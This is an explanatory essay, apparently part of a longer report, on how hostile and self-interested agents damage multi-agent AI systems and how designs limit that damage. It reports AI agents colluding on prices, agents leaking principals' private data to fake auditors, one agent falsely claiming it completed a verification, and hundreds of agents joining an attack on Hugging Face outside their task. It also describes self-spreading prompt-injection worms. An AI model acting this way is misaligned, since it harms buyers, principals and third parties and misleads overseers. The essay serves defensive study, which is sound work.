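The last step protects the system against mutual praise, in which hostile members give each other high scores. Suppose P is pre-trusted, A and B are honest, and X and Y are hostile. P and A each divide their trust equally between the other two honest members. B gives 50% of its trust to P, 40% to A and 10% to X, which once did it a favour. X and Y give all their trust to each other. If a is zero, trust flows from B to X and never returns to the honest members, so X and Y end up with all of it. If a is 0.2, they end up with about 10% between them. Adding 1,000 fake members for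 X and Y to praise would only divide the same 10% among more members.

Kamvar and colleagues simulated attackers who praised one another in a network with 63 good members, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of all members were hostile, about 87% of downloads were fake if members chose sources at random, and about 10% were fake if they used EigenTrust. Much of that 10% came from honest mistakes. Without the pre-trusted members, however, the attackers' praise for one another greatly increased the trust they received. The defence therefore depends on someone choosing a small group correctly at the start, much as certificates depend on an honest authority.

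In another simulation, with 20 hostile members and 53 good ones, the attackers did the most harm when they sent genuine files half of the time, and 28% of all downloads were then fake. The attackers were more efficient when they divided the work, with some members sending only genuine files and using the reputation they earned to praise others that sent only fake ones. For every 500 genuine files they provided, they got about 5,000 fake ones downloaded, roughly twice as many as when each member did both jobs. Ratings can't expose the members that send only genuine files, because nothing they send deserves a bad rating.

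EigenTrust also doesn't deal with a member that sends one infected file in every hundred. In a market of agents, the equivalent would be a seller that makes 99 honest small sales and then cheats on a large one.

A member with a bad reputation can also discard its identity and return under a new name, which is called whitewashing. EigenTrust gives newcomers no trust, but it assigns one download in ten to members with zero trust so that they can prove themselves. An attacker can use such a download to send a fake file, then leave and return under another name. It can also crowd out real newcomers. If 990 of the 1,000 members with zero trust are fakes, the 10 honest ones share only 1% of these trial downloads.

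Kamvar and colleagues suggested requiring new members to read distorted text from an image, which software couldn't do well in 2003. Current models can read such text, and in a population of agents the legitimate members are software too.

Newer designs for agents face the same problem. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, gives each new identity a very small weight. But agents are so easy to create that an attacker can still add enough of them to outweigh the established members. If 100 established members have a weight of 1 each and newcomers have 0.01, an attacker needs 5,000 fake identities instead of 50 to reach one third of the total weight. A program could still create that many, so the protocol also calls for limits on the rate of registration.

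*Fortytwo* (2025), a network in which models rank one another's answers, reduces the influence of members that appear to collude. If a member's reputation falls too low, the network resets it to zero and the member has to retake a test with known answers. The test makes each identity harder to establish, but an attacker with one good model could pass it under many names and then start lying.

### Three auditors and forty-two witnesses

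Fake members can do damage even when there is no vote. Microsoft Research showed this in April 2026 on its internal platform of more than 100 agents, where a false warning about Charlie drew 299 comments from 42 agents. Besides reputation scores, the platform had a 30-minute wait between posts and limits on tool use. Its agents had also been talking and forming relationships for weeks.

In this trial, the attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names, which required only the standard registration. All three told a victim about the same invented audit, and each named the other two as contacts who could confirm it. A cautious agent that checked with those contacts would reach only other agents the attacker controlled.

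Many agents complied. After hearing from all three auditors within eight seconds, one sent back the names of five agents it had exchanged private messages with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another claimed to have completed the verification, but the system's logs showed no sign of it. Some agents refused, and one replied that "a chorus is not a credential". Microsoft Research doesn't say how many agents complied or refused, so the trial shows the attack can work but not how often. Models newer than those on the platform may also be harder to fool.

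Three confirmations are much weaker evidence when one party controls all the witnesses than when the witnesses are independent. For a rough calculation, suppose an agent thinks a claim has a 1% chance of being true, and a witness is five times as likely to confirm it if it is true as if it is false. Three independent confirmations raise the probability to about 56%. If one party controls all three witnesses, they count as one witness at most, and the probability rises to only about 5%.

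Verified links to principals would have helped here, since the platform could have shown the victim that the three auditors had the same owner. They would have done little against the rumour about Charlie, because the commenters were ordinary agents acting for other people. Counting them by principal would have given many separate accusers, even though the whole thread began with one lie that the attacker had told Bob, whose good reputation made it more credible. Some commenters invented details, such as a claim that Charlie had been "probing for access permissions", and each new comment made the post more visible and attracted more agents.

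Corroboration therefore counts only if the sources have separate owners and learned of the matter separately. Microsoft Research recommends checking for independence and recording where information came from, and says that agents shouldn't believe a claim just because several others repeat it. A forum could ask each accuser for a specific message or transaction and check it against the platform's own log. Comments that only repeat the thread would not count, and invented incidents would fail the check. An agent that wants a second opinion can also choose whom to ask, instead of accepting the names it is given. Asking its own principal or the platform's operator would probably have exposed the three auditors.

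## What changes when most members are self-interested?

Classical designs assume a hostile minority and an honest majority that follows the rules even when breaking them would be to its advantage. In an open system, following the rules may lose an agent's principal money, computing time or a better price, and the principal can tell its agent to skip any rule it doesn't benefit from following. Such an agent is self-interested rather than hostile. If one member gains by skipping a rule, most members usually do too, so the number of rule-breakers can exceed any fault bound even if there are no attackers.

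### Free riding on Gnutella

Gnutella, a file-sharing network that appeared in 2000, had no central server, so users searched one another's computers for music and other files. They could download as much as they liked without sharing anything, and sharing used bandwidth and exposed them to copyright lawsuits. Adar and Huberman (2000), in *Free riding on Gnutella*, sampled the network's messages for 24 hours. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses to searches. Of the computers that offered files, about 63% never answered a search, probably because nobody wanted what they had. Free riding was equally common across internet providers and universities, so there was no particular group to exclude.

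People could still find music on Gnutella even though 70% of members didn't do their part, which is far beyond the one-third limit for Byzantine members. The free riders took files but didn't corrupt any. Adar and Huberman saw a danger in the few computers that shared many files, because these had in effect become central servers that a lawsuit or an attack could shut down. They warned that the network might collapse.

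Later work disagrees about how serious the free riding was. *Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated the figures and pointed to worsening performance across the network. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* used mathematical models and found that such networks can work well despite a lot of free riding. Copying a file takes little effort, so a few generous members can serve many others until their connections fill up. A system that needs each member to do substantial work can tolerate far fewer free riders.

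### Making contribution pay

BitTorrent, which Bram Cohen released in 2001, gives people a reason to upload. It splits a file into pieces so that people downloading the same file can swap them. Each user's program uploads to the few partners that have recently sent it data fastest, and it reviews the choice about every ten seconds. A member that stops uploading soon loses its partners. The program also uploads to one partner chosen at random, which gives newcomers their first pieces to trade. Members can exploit these free uploads, and in 2006 researchers in Zurich built BitThief, a program that downloaded whole files without uploading anything.

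BitTorrent's rule resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns one more point by defecting, whatever the other player does.

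A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Suppose that after each round the two play again with probability δ. Against a tit-for-tat player, cooperating throughout earns 2/(1 − δ) points on average, and defecting throughout earns 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if δ is at least one half.

This reasoning fails if both players know which round is last. Neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the start. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them talk, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their total reward.

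Reciprocity also requires the same partners to meet repeatedly. Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent language models in four games of this general kind, and all of them consistently defected when they played only once. The models cooperated when the game was repeated, but much less when their partners kept changing. A reputation system can give new partners a record of past behaviour, but it has the weaknesses described in the previous section.

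### Byzantine, altruistic and rational members

BitTorrent deals with selfish members, and PBFT, the voting protocol for groups of servers, deals with hostile ones. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, wanted a design that could handle both at once. Their BAR model has three kinds of member:

- Byzantine members may do anything, whether or not it benefits them.
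- Altruistic members follow the rules even when breaking them would pay.
- Rational members are self-interested. They depart from the rules if and only if this increases their net benefit, after costs such as bandwidth and storage.

The few users who supplied most of Gnutella's files look like altruists. Aiyer and colleagues assumed that every member that isn't Byzantine is rational, so that their design wouldn't depend on finding altruists. They built a backup service in which members store one another's files, for groups such as 500 students in a dormitory. The service runs on a modified version of PBFT.

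A selfish member of an ordinary PBFT group could save bandwidth by not sending some of its messages and relying on the others to reach a quorum. The modified protocol removes this temptation. Take a group of five with at most one Byzantine member, in which members take turns to propose the next entry in a shared record:

1. Each member keeps a separate queue for every other member. The queue lists the messages it has to send and, in between, the messages it should receive.
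2. If member B owes member A a message, A ignores everything else from B and sends B nothing more until that message arrives.
3. When B's turn to propose comes, it needs replies from three of the other four members.

If B skips its message to A, A will stop replying, and B has to allow for the Byzantine member staying silent as well. That leaves two replies when B needs three, so B could lose its turn and be shut out of the service. Sending the message is a small burden by comparison. In general, a proposer needs n − f − 1 replies from n − 1 other members, and skipping one of them leaves it one short in the worst case. Nobody has to rule on whether B failed to send the message, which A couldn't prove to a third party anyway.

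This argument works only if B is cautious. If B were sure that the group had no Byzantine member, it could skip A and still collect three replies.

Aiyer and colleagues remove other temptations in similar ways. A member that receives a proposal too late has to send a timeout message. If that message were shorter than the proposal, a member might send it even when the proposal arrived on time, to avoid passing the proposal on, so they made the timeout message as long as the longest possible proposal. The group also needs 3f + 2 members instead of the usual 3f + 1, because a slow proposer has a stake in the outcome of its own round and must not help to finish it.

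The prototype handled 15 requests per second. It could back up 100 megabytes to ten machines in under four minutes and recover the data after three of them failed. The guarantee holds only if a trusted authority controls who joins, the designers know what members value, and members gain far more from the service than they give up to take part. It also assumes that rational members don't collude. Aiyer and colleagues count colluders as Byzantine, so the guarantee doesn't cover a coalition of more than f selfish members. The assumption is weak for populations of agents, because many may run on the same model and reach the same conclusion about what benefits them.

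### Allowing for coalitions

A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no member can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) extended this definition from one deviating member at a time to coalitions, and to members that behave arbitrarily. Let σ be the strategies the designer recommends, and let uᵢ(σ) be member i's expected payoff if everyone follows them.

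The strategies are **k-resilient** if no coalition C of up to k members can make any of its own members better off by switching to other strategies τ:

uᵢ(τ_C, σ_−C) ≤ uᵢ(σ) for every i in C.

They are **t-immune** if the members who follow the rules lose nothing when a set T of up to t others does anything at all:

uᵢ(τ_T, σ_−T) ≥ uᵢ(σ) for every i outside T.

A (k, t)-robust equilibrium has both properties, and no coalition can gain by deviating even while t other members misbehave. An ordinary Nash equilibrium is (1, 0)-robust. The first property rules out deviations that benefit only one member of the coalition, which matters if one party has hijacked several agents and doesn't care what happens to the rest.

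*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example that is resilient but not immune. Several agents are negotiating a deal. If all of them stay, each gets a payoff of 2. If any leave, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. No coalition of any size can gain by leaving, so staying is k-resilient for every k. But it isn't even 1-immune, because a single agent that crashes or leaves out of spite reduces every other agent's payoff from 2 to 0.

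Letting the deal go through when at least eight of ten agents stay fixes this. Leaving still earns only 1, so no coalition gains by leaving, and any two agents can now leave without affecting the others. Staying is therefore (k, 2)-robust for a coalition of any size k among the other eight.

Many games have no equilibrium of this kind, though a trusted mediator can sometimes make one possible. Halpern sets out when members can get the same result by exchanging messages instead. If n > 3k + 3t, they can do so without knowing one another's payoffs. With k = 0 this becomes n > 3t, the limit from the Byzantine generals problem. Withstanding a selfish coalition of two and two arbitrary members (k = 2, t = 2) takes at least 13 members. Stronger assumptions, such as secure cryptography, lower the number.

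### The price of malice

An attacker that can't break a guarantee may still leave everyone else worse off. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) measures this harm with the price of malice, which compares the worst stable outcome when some members are malicious and the rest are selfish with the worst one when all are selfish. A value of 2 means that malice makes the worst stable outcome twice as bad.

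One example is a game about computer viruses, played on a grid of 110 computers with ten columns and eleven rows. Each computer has a different owner, who can pay 1 for protection or risk a loss of 10. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to all unprotected neighbours. The owner of an unprotected computer in a connected group of k such computers has an expected loss of 10k/110, so protection is worth buying only if the group would have more than 11 members.

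In one stable outcome, the owners in every second column buy protection. Each unprotected column then forms a separate group of 11, so every owner has an expected cost of 1 and the total is 110. Suppose a malicious member in a protected column falsely claims to have protection. The virus can pass through its computer, which joins two unprotected columns into a group of 23 and more than doubles the expected loss of the owners in them. The table shows the effect of placing more liars in neighbouring protected columns when the other owners don't know that liars exist.

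| Malicious members | Total expected cost to the others | Compared with no malice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 133 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 180 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 251 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 346 | 3.1 |

The damage grows faster than the number of liars because each additional liar enlarges the group and raises the risk for everyone already in it.

The result can be quite different if owners know there is a liar but not where. Suppose there is one liar, and each owner plans for the worst possible location. In one stable outcome, the owners in the middle row buy protection too, which cuts each unprotected column into two groups of five. The liar can then join only two of these small groups, and the total cost is about 87, less than the 110 that the owners paid when nobody was malicious.

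Fear helps here because selfish owners otherwise buy too little protection, since each pays the full price while the neighbours also benefit. Moscibroda and colleagues call the possible improvement the Fear Factor. They prove that in this game it can't exceed 48/√π, or about 27, but say only that the gain can "potentially" occur. It also depends on owners knowing the number of liars and being extremely cautious. In a file-sharing network, frightened members might instead stop uploading, which would make everyone worse off.

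Malicious members can also prevent a stable outcome. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two are always enough in this game if the other members don't suspect anything. The two malicious members repeatedly announce that they have dropped their protection and then restored it, so their neighbours keep changing their own decisions.

### Sellers that cooperate too well

The examples so far treat cooperation as the goal, but a market depends on sellers competing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on a Bertrand pricing game, a standard model in which sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. Each experiment had three to eight agents, which all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each aimed to maximise its own profit. Economic theory predicts that if the game is played once, the sellers will undercut one another until the price is close to 10.

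When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every means of direct communication, the agents still colluded by using a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

The reasoning behind tit-for-tat helps explain how this can be stable. Suppose n sellers share the market equally at a high price. If one undercuts the others, it takes the whole market for a round, but then a price war wipes out everyone's profits. Keeping the price high pays better if the chance of another round is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 67% for three sellers and 88% for eight. So the prospect of future dealings can keep prices high, just as it keeps people uploading on BitTorrent. The public board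 makes this easier because sellers can see at once if a rival has cut its price.

None of the agents was hostile to the other sellers, and none would have counted as faulty under a fault bound for the group, but buyers paid higher prices. Closing the private channel was evidently not enough to prevent collusion, and hiding the listings from sellers would be difficult because a seller could pose as a buyer. Anthropic connects the collusion with how similarly its agents behave, so a market with agents from several companies might be more competitive. Anthropic doesn't report how high prices went or how many times it ran the game, so the size of the problem is hard to judge.

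### Deposits and contracts

Anthropic points out that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". A deposit gives them something to lose. Suppose an agent can gain g by cheating and the platform catches cheats with probability p. If a cheat that gets caught keeps the gain but forfeits a deposit of D, cheating doesn't pay as long as

pD > g.

If a seller can make $40 by lying about a coat and has a one-in-four chance of getting caught, the deposit has to be more than $160 to make lying unprofitable on average. If the platform wrongly confiscates that deposit in 1% of honest sales, honest sellers lose an average of about $1.60 per sale. A Byzantine member may not care about losing its deposit, so the design still needs a fault bound for members that don't respond to incentives.

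A contract can work in a similar way without anyone paying money in advance. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above agree that anyone who defects against a cooperating partner must give that partner 1.5 points. Defecting against a cooperator now earns 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a defector earns 1.5 points, which is more than the 1 point for defecting too. Cooperation is therefore the better choice whatever the other player does. Any transfer above 1 point has this effect.

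Tewolde and colleagues compared contracts with repeated play, reputation and mediators. A mediator is a trusted program that plays for anyone who delegates to it, following a plan the players know in advance. For example, it might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation among capable models. When they simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common, cooperation under the mechanisms increased. This is encouraging, because such selection normally favours defection. But the contracts changed the payoffs directly, so a player couldn't sign one and then fail to pay.

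Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested agents that had to write their own contracts. Two agents crossed a small board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour for each step. On some boards, each agent needed two of the other's chips to reach the goal. The agents could promise to use their chips for each other's steps, but nothing forced them to do so. Without contracts, they failed to keep 32% of their promises on average, from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model.

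In one version, a separate model turned the agents' agreement into code that transferred the chips automatically. An agent that had run out of the promised chips scored zero for the whole game. In another version, the agreement stayed in ordinary language, and the model read the negotiation at each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move.

| Type of agreement | Both agents reached the goal, on boards where each needed the other |
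|---|---|
| No contract | 61% |
| Contract in ordinary language | 46% |
| Contract in code | 79% |

The contracts in ordinary language covered about as many squares as those in code. With either kind, the agents usually needed more trades to finish, but agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed only half as many. When they refused a trade, they nearly always cited the existing contract, even though it wasn't enough to get them to the goal. So a contract can do harm by making agents think everything is settled.

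The experiment supports writing contracts in code, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the harsh penalty, because Wyse and colleagues didn't vary the penalty. Most models played each board only once per type of contract, always against a copy of themselves. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may cope better with contracts in ordinary language.

In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an ARIA interview about a project it funded, the researcher Samuele Marro describes pairs of agents that negotiated agreements and put them on a blockchain as smart contracts, programs that carry out the terms automatically. Marro says nobody can undermine this kind of enforcement, but the interview gives no figures.

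Code can enforce only the conditions it can check. A smart contract can release a payment when a courier confirms delivery, but it can't check whether the coat in the parcel is worn. Someone has to judge that, which gives a dishonest seller a reason to deceive or bribe them. In Wyse and colleagues' study, the model that interpreted agreements was highly accurate, but neither player was trying to mislead it.

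## How does one hostile member's influence spread?

A hostile agent can do far more damage through other agents than through its own vote or dishonest trades. It can send them an instruction that they obey and pass on, or argue for a claim until they believe it. An agent either forwards an instruction or doesn't, so the spread depends on how many others each compromised agent gets to forward it. Opinions change gradually, and their spread depends on how much weight agents give to one another's views and how firmly they hold their own.

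### When a message dies out

Suppose a message tells every agent that receives it to do something harmful and then send the message to three peers. If each peer has a 30% chance of complying, an agent that obeys turns 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others on average, so the outbreak tends to shrink with each round of forwarding. At 40% the average is 1.2, and the outbreak tends to grow. In general, if each agent contacts c peers and each peer complies with probability p, the message is certain to die out when

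c × p < 1.

The same threshold separates an epidemic from an outbreak that dies out. The mathematics behind it, the theory of branching processes, dates from the 1870s.

| Starting from one agent that obeys | 30% comply | 40% comply |
|---|---|---|
| Others turned by each agent, on average | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Agents turned in the tenth round, on average | 0.35 | 6.2 |
| Chance that the message eventually dies out | 100% | 56% |

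A message with a 30% chance of persuading each peer is below the threshold, but it still turns ten agents on average, counting the first. At 40%, which is above the threshold, the message still often fails, since there is a 22% chance that the first three peers all refuse.

Making agents harder to fool helps less if a hostile message also reaches more of them. If 30 agents read each forum post that carries the message, and 4% of them comply by reposting it, each post leads to an average of 1.2 new ones, which is enough to keep the message spreading.

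The condition also applies to agents that create copies of themselves. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulates agents that each try to create eight copies, subject to approval. When an average of 0.9 copies per agent were approved, no population grew to 100,000 agents. At an average of 1.1, 21% of populations did, even though the approver refused about 86% of the requests.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that in real populations, repeated contacts, limited capacity and shared causes of failure all move the threshold, so operators have to estimate it for their own system. In a finite population, for example, more and more messages go to agents that have already obeyed. If agents choose their three peers at random, a message that spreads widely at 40% compliance eventually turns about 31% of a large population.

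An average compliance rate is misleading when agents fail on the same messages. Suppose all the agents are copies of one model, and four of ten test messages fool every copy while the other six fool none. The average is 40%, but an attacker who finds one of the four has a message that every agent obeys.

### A message that went round in circles

Microsoft Research tested a self-spreading message on its internal platform, where the rumour about Charlie had spread. The attacker sent one message to one agent in a test group of six and did nothing more. In the message, which was presented as a relay game, the attacker asked for private data from the principal's wallet and told the agent to forward the instructions to another agent of its choice.

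All six agents disclosed data and passed the message on. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, stopping only when the agents reached their action limits. By then it had triggered more than 100 model calls, which the victims' principals had to pay for.

Each agent forwarded the message to only one peer, so c was 1 and the message could keep spreading only if almost every agent complied. All six agents complied, which suggests a high compliance rate but doesn't establish one. Even at a rate of 70%, six agents in a row would comply about 12% of the time. Microsoft Research describes one run and doesn't say how many others failed.

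The safeguards that Microsoft Research suggests include limits on how fast messages spread and how many hops they can make between agents. If each agent turns 1.2 others on average, a limit of five hops after the first agent keeps the expected number of victims to about ten. But a hop limit works only if the platform recognises a forwarded message as the same message. When Charlie questioned Bob on the attacker's behalf, it wrote its own questions, so a hop counter would have started again from zero.

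These hidden chains appeared elsewhere on the platform. Agents sent the attacker summaries of other agents' private messages, in one case within seconds. Some forwarded invented security alerts to their human principals, so the attacker reached people it had never contacted. An agent in the middle of such a chain sees an ordinary request from another agent. Tracing the request back to the attacker requires a record of all the traffic, and in an open population possibly nobody has one.

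Microsoft Research also saw early signs of resistance. One agent, whose instructions included only a general line about protecting its principal's data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a manifesto on privacy that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later used the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before, and some newcomers adopted the privacy norm before they faced an attack.

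The manifesto lowered p in the branching condition, but there are no figures for how much, and only a few agents took up this role unprompted. The manifesto spread much as the rumour about Charlie did, through a popular post that other agents repeated. An attacker could spread bad security advice the same way.

### Tests on other systems

Researchers had demonstrated self-spreading messages before. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari showed that a malicious prompt could copy itself from one language-model agent to another. In another early experiment, a prompt called Morris II spread through email assistants that stored incoming messages and drew on them when writing new ones.

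*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also known as ClawWorm, tested an attack on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models on private networks, though the rate varied widely between models. At the overall rate, an agent that approaches two peers compromises 1.26 of them on average, which is above the threshold.

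The attack weakened as it spread, mostly because agents reworded the text when they passed it on. The longest chains in the tests had five hops. OpenClaw's own isolation setting stopped the attack completely, but Zhang and colleagues found that the controls that would break the cycle were not enabled in any of the public configurations they examined.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack that spread between assistants that could not message one another. Each simulated user had a private assistant, and the users exchanged ordinary files such as reports. An assistant that read a planted file stored the attacker's text in its memory and later wrote it into a new file, which another user's assistant read. In the main version, the infected assistants also sent their files to an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the original wording. Without that service, the text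 degraded each time it passed to another assistant.

The largest simulations had 30 assistants and three planted files. Assistants infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this average fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those on GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In smaller groups, an assistant that read an infected file adopted the attacker's goal 69–100% of the time, depending on the model. But only 18–55% of the files that clean assistants read were infected. Limited exposure to infected files therefore did more to contain the spread than the assistants' resistance to the attacker's goal.

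The attack also spread less evenly than the averages suggest. In the large simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the infections. One file led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. Wiping an assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the assistant can pick up the attack's text again from a file. Screening the most widely read files could prevent many infections with modest overhead, and blocking connections to unknown services would disable the main version of the attack.

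### Opinions that agents adopt

An agent that obeys nobody can still end up believing a false claim because a colleague keeps repeating it. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, analyse this with a model that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another. An opinion here is a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability an agent gives to a claim. In a simple version of the model, each agent updates its opinion every round as follows:

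new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × weighted average of its neighbours' opinions.

The number s is the agent's stubbornness. An agent with s = 1 never moves, and one with s = 0 simply adopts the average of what it hears. (The full model also gives some weight to the agent's own opinion from the previous round.)

Suppose that an attacker always reports 1 for a false claim. The honest agents all start at 0, have the same stubbornness, and give the attacker a weight of w and one another the rest. Once their shared opinion x stops changing, it must satisfy

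x = (1 − s)(w + (1 − w)x),

which gives

x = (1 − s)w / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − w)).

In a group of six where each honest agent listens equally to the other five, w is 0.2. If s = 0, the formula gives 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the honest agents eventually adopt the attacker's position completely. They move to 0.2 after one round, 0.36 after two and 0.89 after ten. If s = 0.5, the formula gives 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, and the honest agents come close to that value within three rounds. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.17 to a wrong answer will usually still choose the right one, unless it was already unsure.

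The table shows where honest agents end up in groups of different sizes, again with equal weights.

| Stubbornness (s) | 3 agents (w = 0.5) | 6 agents (w = 0.2) | 21 agents (w = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Adding honest agents permanently dilutes the attacker's influence if those agents are at least somewhat stubborn; otherwise, it only delays the attacker's capture of the group. However, stubborn agents also resist correction when they are wrong.

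Abedini and colleagues tested whether language-model agents behave like this. They had groups of four to eight agents, one of them an attacker, discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report a probability for each option. They used six language models and 100 questions from each of two tests, one on common sense and one on choosing software tools. The agents knew nothing about the equations. When the researchers later fitted the full model to the reported probabilities, it accounted for 85–98% of the variation, depending on the language model and the test. When they fitted it only to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict the last three, it accounted for 77–97%.

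This is good evidence that a simple formula can describe small groups of agents, although the prediction was fairly easy because opinions usually settle within ten rounds. The experiments also matched the formula's predictions about what protects a group. Attacks generally succeeded less often in larger groups and against more stubborn agents, and more often when the attacker was at the centre of a star-shaped network. We don't yet know whether the same holds for hundreds of agents with different histories and goals.

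### Adjusting trust

Reducing w, the weight that honest agents give the attacker, limits the attacker's influence without making honest agents more stubborn towards everyone else. To estimate whom to trust, Abedini and colleagues had the system's operator first ask the agents ten questions whose answers it already knew. Each agent's trust score was the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. The operator attached this score to every message from that agent and told the others to rely on the scores more than on a simple majority.

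An adaptive attacker can answer the warm-up questions correctly and start lying afterwards, like the EigenTrust attackers who earned a reputation with genuine files. To counter this, the operator can keep updating the scores using a random 20% of the later questions. The table gives the attack success rate, which here is the share of honest agents' correct first answers that had become wrong by the end. It counts only questions that all the honest agents answered correctly with no attacker present.

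| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores, ordinary attacker | Fixed scores, adaptive attacker | Updated scores, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well against an ordinary attacker but were much worse than no scores against an adaptive one, because the honest agents had instructions to believe whoever scored highly. Updating the scores recovered most of the loss, but against an adaptive attacker, three of the five models still did worse with updated scores than with no scores.

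Abedini and colleagues also tried giving every agent the same starting score, with no warm-up for the adaptive attacker to exploit. They report results for this version only against the ordinary attacker, where it helped four of the five models.

All these versions judge an agent by the answer it gives before discussion begins. An attacker could therefore keep a high score by always answering correctly at first and then arguing for a wrong answer. The experiments did not test this attack. The method also needs a central operator with a supply of questions that have known answers and look like ordinary work.

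### Peers as a reason to continue

Agents can influence one another without any attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's account for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes an agent that gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue.

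Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the board's research into cheating to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

It is hard to tell how much the agents' peers influenced them. Anderson notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the example of others may mainly have given them an excuse. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI agents to analyse most of the records, and found errors in that analysis.

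### Is the spread easy to stop?

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that a short warning stopped almost all spread, in their experiments, of messages designed for agents to adopt and pass on. A language model wrote the messages and improved them over many generations. Some promoted an ideology, and others asked for an action, such as running an unknown program. In one setting, six agents worked on a software project. In the other, an agent met one new agent at a time and lost its conversation history after each meeting, so a message could survive only in the agent's files.

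Messages spread in both settings, but harmful ones spread less well than benign ones. A message that promoted AI dominance over humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash but not among those on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Many messages also changed as they travelled. One began as an argument for American dominance and ended as a note about the software the agents were running on. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the message on.

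The warning was a paragraph, in an agent's standing instructions, about patterns of thought that promote their own spread. No message got past it in the main tests, even when the researchers evolved new messages to defeat it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to delete the message from its files.

Messages also failed to spread on a simulated social network modelled on Moltbook, unless the researchers combined them with conventional malware. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the attack. On the real Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempted attacks but no evidence that any was very successful. They call the risk "real but currently limited".

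These results are encouraging, but failing to find a working message doesn't prove that none exists. The attack on GPT-5.6 Luna in *Share-Borne AI Virus* took 4,002 trial runs to develop. Early on, it looked about as unpromising as a similar attack on Grok 4.6, which the researchers abandoned after 571 runs because of the cost. Stronger models may therefore make attacks more expensive but not impossible.

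The warning also targets messages that include a request to copy them. Such a warning might not have stopped the agents in the OpenAI incident, who had their own reason to join the attack because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Anderson suggests that the weak spread in *Mind Viruses* may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would arise and catch on in a real population.

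## Which structures keep the damage local?

Some design choices limit the damage even if a hostile member ignores every rule and goes unnoticed, whereas a warning in an agent's instructions helps only if the agent heeds it. These choices determine who checks whose work, what each agent can reach and how much it can spend. Some can also help keep the spread of hostile messages below the threshold for an outbreak.

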